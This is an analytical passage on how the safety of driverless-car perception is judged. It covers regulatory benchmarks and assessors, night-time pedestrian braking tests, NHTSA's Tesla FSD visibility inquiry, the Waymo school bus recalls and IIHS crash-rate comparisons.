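Critics can point out that a manufacturer may satisfy most of these rules with a target it sets itself, because "competent and careful" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and 40% of those deaths involve a driver who was drunk or speeding (invented figures). A manufacturer that compares its cars with all drivers has a target of one death per 100 million miles. If it leaves out the drunk and speeding drivers, the target drops to about 0.6, and it needs far more evidence to show that its cars meet it. Proposed wording for the UN guidance would require manufacturers to explain how they apply the benchmark but would not favor any approach, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

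A universal pass mark for detectors would mean little, because scores depend heavily on the test conditions. Developers would also tune their systems to any fixed public test.

This reply is convincing for component scores but much less so for vehicle behaviour. The EU's limits for crossing pedestrians show that regulators can set a clear minimum without dictating how the detector works. For the detector itself, regulators could require the developer to state the pass mark, the mix of test conditions and the number of independent cases before verification starts. This would not prescribe a pass mark, but it would prevent anyone from choosing one after seeing the results.

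### Who pays the assessor

In European type approval, a national authority grants the approval, but technical services, which are often private testing companies, can do much of the assessment. The manufacturer normally pays the technical service and can choose both which one to use and which country to apply in, so a lenient assessor may attract business. This matters more because of mutual recognition under the 1958 agreement, by which one country's approval opens the markets of the others. Switzerland asked whether the new regulation's paragraph on the powers of authorities would also apply to countries that receive approved vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain's representative answered that it would apply only to countries that grant the approval.

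Defenders can reply that outside assessors need years of experience with such systems, and that someone has to pay them. The authority can also repeat tests, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval. The UN Regulation isn't in force, so no one can yet tell whether assessors will be too lenient under it. Regulators could reduce that risk cheaply by assigning the technical service themselves.

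### What outsiders can read

Anyone can read the UN and EU rules for free, but ISO sells its standards. The free preview of ISO/PAS 8800 contains little more than the table of contents and the introduction. A researcher or crash victim who wants to check whether a company followed the specification has to buy it, and may need several others that it refers to. Hawkins's guide fills part of this gap, and UL lets people read UL 4600 online for free.

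ISO and its national members rely on sales of standards to fund their work, and the price is trivial for a carmaker. Manufacturers rarely publish the full safety case, which is a greater obstacle for outsiders than the price of the standards. Without the full safety case, even a reader who has every standard can't check whether a particular detector's verification data were independent.

### From missed signs to missed frames

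ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. Its users start with safety requirements that other engineers have already assigned to the AI system, and an error in that earlier step can invalidate all the later safety work.

Hawkins starts with a limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without giving the figure, and turns it into a requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Suppose a car passes 50 stop signs in 1,000 miles, and its camera takes 60 frames of each within that range. If the missed frames are scattered at random, the detector misses about three frames of each sign and practically never misses a whole sign. But a detector that finds 95% of signs in every frame and the other 5% in none also meets the requirement, and it would miss an average of 2.5 stop signs in 1,000 miles.

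Defenders of the standards usually argue that companies should use them together. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover the analysis of the whole vehicle, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify the detailed requirements they derive from that analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, still find the standards too general. They propose linking each safety requirement to measurable properties of the dataset and to the evidence that verifies them.

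Such links help only if the first requirement uses the right measure, which for stop signs is the share the car recognises in time to stop.

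## What have outside tests and road records shown?

Most people outside a car company cannot run its detector on their own data, but they can buy the finished car and drive it at a dummy, or count crashes among cars already in service. Both methods measure how the whole car performs, so telling whether perception or planning failed takes further evidence.

### Braking for a dummy at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, rates cars on how well they brake automatically for pedestrians. In 2022 it added a nighttime test. Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic rating or no credit, according to its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

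In a later IIHS comparison, the systems on average braked later and slowed the car less at night with low beams than in daylight, but with high beams their performance was close to that in daylight. High beams change what the camera can record but not the brakes or the planner, which suggests that perception is the main cause of the weaker performance at night.

Newer cars did better in night-time tests by AAA, the American motoring club, avoiding the pedestrian dummy in 60% of tests in 2025, up from zero in 2019, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports. The article concludes that the technology is significantly reducing night-time crashes with pedestrians. A track test can't show that, because it counts only collisions with a dummy in a few set scenes.

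### The same dummy in different clothes

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether things that make pedestrians easier for people to see also help cars. They drove three small 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. The dummy crossed from the near or the far side, under three levels of street lighting, and in four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, and black clothes with reflective strips at the joints and limbs. Two more conditions used high beams, so each car was tested in 26 conditions.

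The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of its 53 trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% of 55, and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59. These are some of the average speed reductions for the two weaker cars:

| Dummy's clothing | Light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Low beams only | 0% | 30% |
| Black | High beams only | 40% | 68% |
| Black | Low beams, bright street lighting | some braking | 84% |
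| White | Low beams, bright street lighting | more than 40% | about 34% |
| Reflective jacket | Low beams, bright street lighting | 0% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | Low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 0% |

The strips make a walking person much easier for human drivers to recognise, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy wearing them. Both had slowed for the same dummy in plain black under the same street lights. Only the clothing had changed, so the fault must lie in how the software detected or classified the dummy, or in its confidence threshold for braking. Kidd and Spivey suggest the strips may have broken the human outline into separate pieces.

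The ranking depends on the measure used. The Honda did slightly better than the Mazda at avoiding collisions, but the Mazda reduced its speed more on average, by 41% against 22%. From 40 km/h, those reductions mean the Mazda would hit the dummy at about 24 km/h and the Honda at about 31 km/h.

The Subaru's only collision was with the dummy wearing strips. One failure in 53 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9% in these conditions. That upper limit is probably higher, because most trials repeated the same approach to the same dummy.

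Road workers also wear reflective strips, but on fluorescent clothing instead of black. Kidd and Spivey did not determine whether cars would respond better to that combination. AAA tested a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. SMIRK's filter had trouble with a simulated construction worker, and some production cars evidently have trouble with real workwear, although the causes may differ.

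Test organisations can miss such a weakness because they use dummies built to common requirements. Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage carmakers to design their software narrowly around those dummies, and recommend dressing the dummies in more varied clothing. A team that keeps testing on one set of images faces the same problem, but here the whole industry knows the test. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, now varies the conditions around its fixed scenarios. A carmaker can no longer do well by handling one exact scene, but it can still tune its system to the published list of variations.

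### Pedestrian crashes in light and darkness

IIHS has also compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without pedestrian braking. In a 2022 study that Kidd and Spivey cite, the system reduced the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%. There was no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

So the systems work in ordinary traffic, which no internal test can establish. But nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, so the reduction in deaths is probably smaller than the reduction in crashes. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that unlit roads account for 15% of pedestrian crashes but 40% of pedestrian deaths, and that the system prevents none of either there and 32% of both elsewhere. It would then prevent 27% of all pedestrian crashes (0.85 × 32%) but only 19% of deaths (0.60 × 32%).

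Crash records alone can't show why the benefit disappears in the dark. Unlit roads often have higher speed limits, so a car might detect a pedestrian at its usual distance and still have too little room to stop. The track tests make poor detection the more likely explanation, since darkness reduced braking even though the test speed stayed at 40 km/h. The crash study predates the improvement AAA measured, so newer cars may do better on unlit roads.

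### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Official investigations give much more detail about individual failures. One of the largest investigations covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

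NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and had escalated the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only just before impact.

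FSD's perception seems to have failed in two ways. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in every one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software also did not recognise that its view was poor, or recognised it too late. The second failure makes the first more dangerous, because a driver who gets no warning has less reason to take over.

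Planning may also have contributed. A cautious system would slow down as visibility fell, even before it identified the cause. The published summaries don't establish whether the cars slowed, how attentive the drivers were, or whether radar would have prevented the crashes. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

Tesla's fix shows how slowly a field failure can lead to a correction. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update to the warning system the day after submitting it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

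We can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove in fog, dust or glare. The count may also be too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no one at the wheel stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and past children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry the next month. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo had by then driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two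 million a week, so other cases were likely.

In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a 20 August release that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses. After the change, the software could classify a correctly waiting car as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the road. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

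According to this account, the car had detected the bus and was already giving way to it, so a perfect detection score would not have revealed the fault. The fault was in how the software responded to a detection, as in the Uber crash in Tempe. Waymo validated a fix and had installed it in all the cars by 17 November.

Other incidents don't fit this explanation so neatly:

| Incident | Account of the cause | Type of failure |
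|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, September 2025 | Waymo said the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle | Perception, or a planner too willing to pass a bus it couldn't see fully |
| Incidents covered by the recall | The software wrongly concluded that the car was obstructing the bus | Prediction and planning |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker told the car that the bus's signals weren't active | Human error, after the software had asked for help |
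| Other incidents after the fix | NHTSA is still investigating | Unknown |

The Atlanta explanation comes from a statement in *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* (ConsumerAffairs). Both it and the later explanation could be true, since a car can recognise a school bus without detecting its signals.

The Austin case is the best documented. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car's software presumably couldn't determine whether the signals were active, which is a weakness in perception, but stopping and requesting help was a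 sensible response. Investigators haven't yet determined the probable cause.

Waymo also worked with the Austin school district to record bus lights in different patterns and conditions, according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. These recordings suggest that the problem was at least partly in perception, not just prediction.

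### Did the correction work?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Austin district alone documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing.

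These incidents show that a correction can pass a company's own validation without ending the behaviour on the road, though it may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after it was longer. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next six (invented figures), most would have happened after the correction even though the monthly rate had halved. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because the total is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

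Waymo replies that it has greatly improved and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and Waymo is cited only if a camera or police officer catches the violation.

The Austin district had earlier asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours until it had fixed the problem. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company disagreed with the risk assessment and declined. Waymo answered that it has 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. A fleet can have a much better crash record than human drivers and still repeatedly break an important rule. The crash figure helps show whether the service as a whole reduces harm, but it provides little evidence about the risk to a child who steps out from behind a bus.

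In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). The car's sensors may not have had a clear view of the child until the last moment. If so, the important question is whether the planner should have driven more slowly past parked cars near a school at drop-off time.

### Waymo's crash rate

The most careful independent comparison so far, the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

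The difficulty was to count the same kind of crash for both. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot. People report far less, and about half of all human crashes never reach the police. The researchers therefore worked through the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 in several steps:

1. They removed hundreds of duplicate records, and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. This left 736 crashes across all companies.
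2. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. An airbag deployment counted, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. About 22% qualified.
3. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation.
4. They divided the 64 crashes by Waymo's 50 million driverless miles.

That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive:

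$$1-\frac{64/50}{4.06}\approx0.68.$$

With 64 crashes, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% fewer.

The second step is more uncertain. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. To erase the difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 of Waymo's driverless crashes, which seems unlikely because that is nearly a quarter of all the crashes they judged too minor across all companies. The comparison could also understate the difference, because people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report, which makes the human rate look too low.

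IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than people did. They also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The last figure is relevant to false alarms because one would expect cars that often braked hard for objects that weren't there to be rear-ended more often than other cars.

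This evidence covers the performance of whole cars in the places where Waymo chose to run them. Slower driving, detailed maps or a cautious planner could each lower the crash rate without better detection. The study compares Waymo with human drivers, so it can't show whether the company's internal tests had predicted a higher or lower crash rate.

### Objections to the comparison, and replies

One objection is that the software keeps changing. The study ends in 2024, before the August 2025 release that caused the school bus fault. An average over many releases can also make a bad one hard to detect. If one release covers 5% of the miles and crashes twice as often as the others, the overall rate rises by only 5%.

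Supporters can reply that the record has stayed good as the miles have accumulated. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed Waymo's own data on nearly 100 million miles to mid-2025 and found 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. This makes it unlikely that updates had often caused serious harm up to then, but it doesn't show that the next release will be safe.

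Results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller difference may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024, and the sample was small. If the sample had contained five crashes, for instance, the true rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to more than twice it. The Austin figure is not evidence that Waymo is worse than human drivers there, but it does show that a low crash rate in Phoenix guarantees little about a new city.

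The 64 crashes are too few, and mostly too minor, to infer much from them about the death rate, which takes hundreds of millions of miles to measure. Slotkin's figure for serious injuries is more relevant to deaths, but fatal crashes may have different causes from those that injure people.

Critics also point out that robotaxis drive some of their miles empty, and a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. This weakens the injury comparison, but not the 68% figure, which includes crashes without injuries. The record also reflects the combined performance of the cars and the remote workers who help them. A larger fleet would need more remote workers or less frequent help, and either change could affect safety.

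IIHS president David Harkey said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Waymo's former competitor Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. They also say their method, reading every crash description by hand, is unsustainable as fleets grow. In a comment to the government, IIHS asks NHTSA to require standard mileage reports and to make its crash reports consistent with its other databases.

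### What a fleet can record about itself

Legal duties to report mostly concern crashes and other serious events, and a car can't log a pedestrian it never detected. Companies therefore look for indirect signs of misses:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | Failures that ended in contact | Every miss that ended well |
| Near misses, such as hard braking | Late detections | Complete misses in which nobody braked |
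| Disagreement between sensors | A person whom the lidar registered and the camera didn't | People whom both sensors missed |
| Later relabelling of recordings | Objects that software or annotators can find with more time | Objects that no recording shows clearly, and recordings nobody kept |
| Cameras, police and witnesses outside the car | Violations that the car itself did not register | Places where nobody is watching |

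Near misses need interpretation because a car may brake hard after detecting a pedestrian late, after a pedestrian runs out suddenly, or because of a false alarm. With a supervised system such as FSD, the driver's braking is another clue, but drivers also brake out of impatience or nerves.

Disagreement between sensors can yield an estimate of recall without any human labels. Suppose the camera finds 900 pedestrians, the lidar finds 950, and 880 appear in both lists. If the two sensors miss people independently, the camera's recall among the pedestrians whom the lidar found should match its recall among all pedestrians:

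$$\text{camera recall}\approx\frac{880}{950}=0.926.$$

Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations similarly, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. The estimate implies about 972 pedestrians in all, of whom both sensors missed only one or two. But if 30 people were invisible to both, perhaps because of heavy spray, the true total is 1,000 and the camera's recall is 0.90. The recall estimate is then too high, as it is with shared labelling errors.

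A car with only one type of sensor can't make this check. It can compare one camera with another, or an early frame with a later one, but glare or dust may affect all of them at once. Comparing frames helps most when a pedestrian suddenly appears at 12 metres, because the person must have been nearby a second before. Engineers can use such jumps to choose which recordings to check backwards.

Relabelling gives the most direct measure of misses if the company chooses the recordings at random. If cars upload only the moments that their software flagged as unusual, annotators will find many late detections but almost no objects that the software missed entirely. Random recordings are mostly uneventful, so finding each miss through labelling is expensive.

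The school bus case shows both the value and the limits of field monitoring. Waymo's monitoring picked up a car that drove on too early on 22 September, before any citation. Its engineers noticed a rise in such events and traced the cause in October, although no crash had alerted them. Presumably this worked because the car had recognised the stop arm, so its log contained evidence of the violation. If a car fails to recognise the stop arm, its log may show an ordinary drive past a parked bus. The buses in Austin, however, carry cameras that film every vehicle that passes while the arm is out, whatever the car's software registered.

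### Internal scores beside field results

Companies rarely publish internal test scores alongside field results, so researchers can seldom measure directly how much the two differ for one product. Waymo publishes its miles and crashes, but the crash comparisons don't include recall figures for its detector. Kidd and Spivey measured how three cars braked without knowing the makers' own test results. SMIRK's developers published both internal and independent results, but the system has never been used on a road.

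NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla could bring the two together. On 2 July 2026, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency demanded records of Tesla's internal testing alongside data on the crashes. It asked for:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- any validation in poor visibility from before or after the move to cameras alone, and comparisons between software versions
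- the definition of "regressions", a measure that Tesla often uses in internal documents about the system's performance, and whether that definition has changed
- everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us"
- for each crash, the software version, the speed at impact, the video, and the time between the last visibility warning and the collision

With these records, investigators could check whether a version that did well in Tesla's fog tests later lost track of a vehicle in real fog. They could also see whether Tesla changed its measure of success between versions, which would make its internal scores hard to compare. Tesla may not have all the data, so the letter includes a request to explain how performance should differ where it has no measurements.

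Outsiders may never see the answers, because manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. The agency also asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but those totals would not show how many miles were driven in fog.
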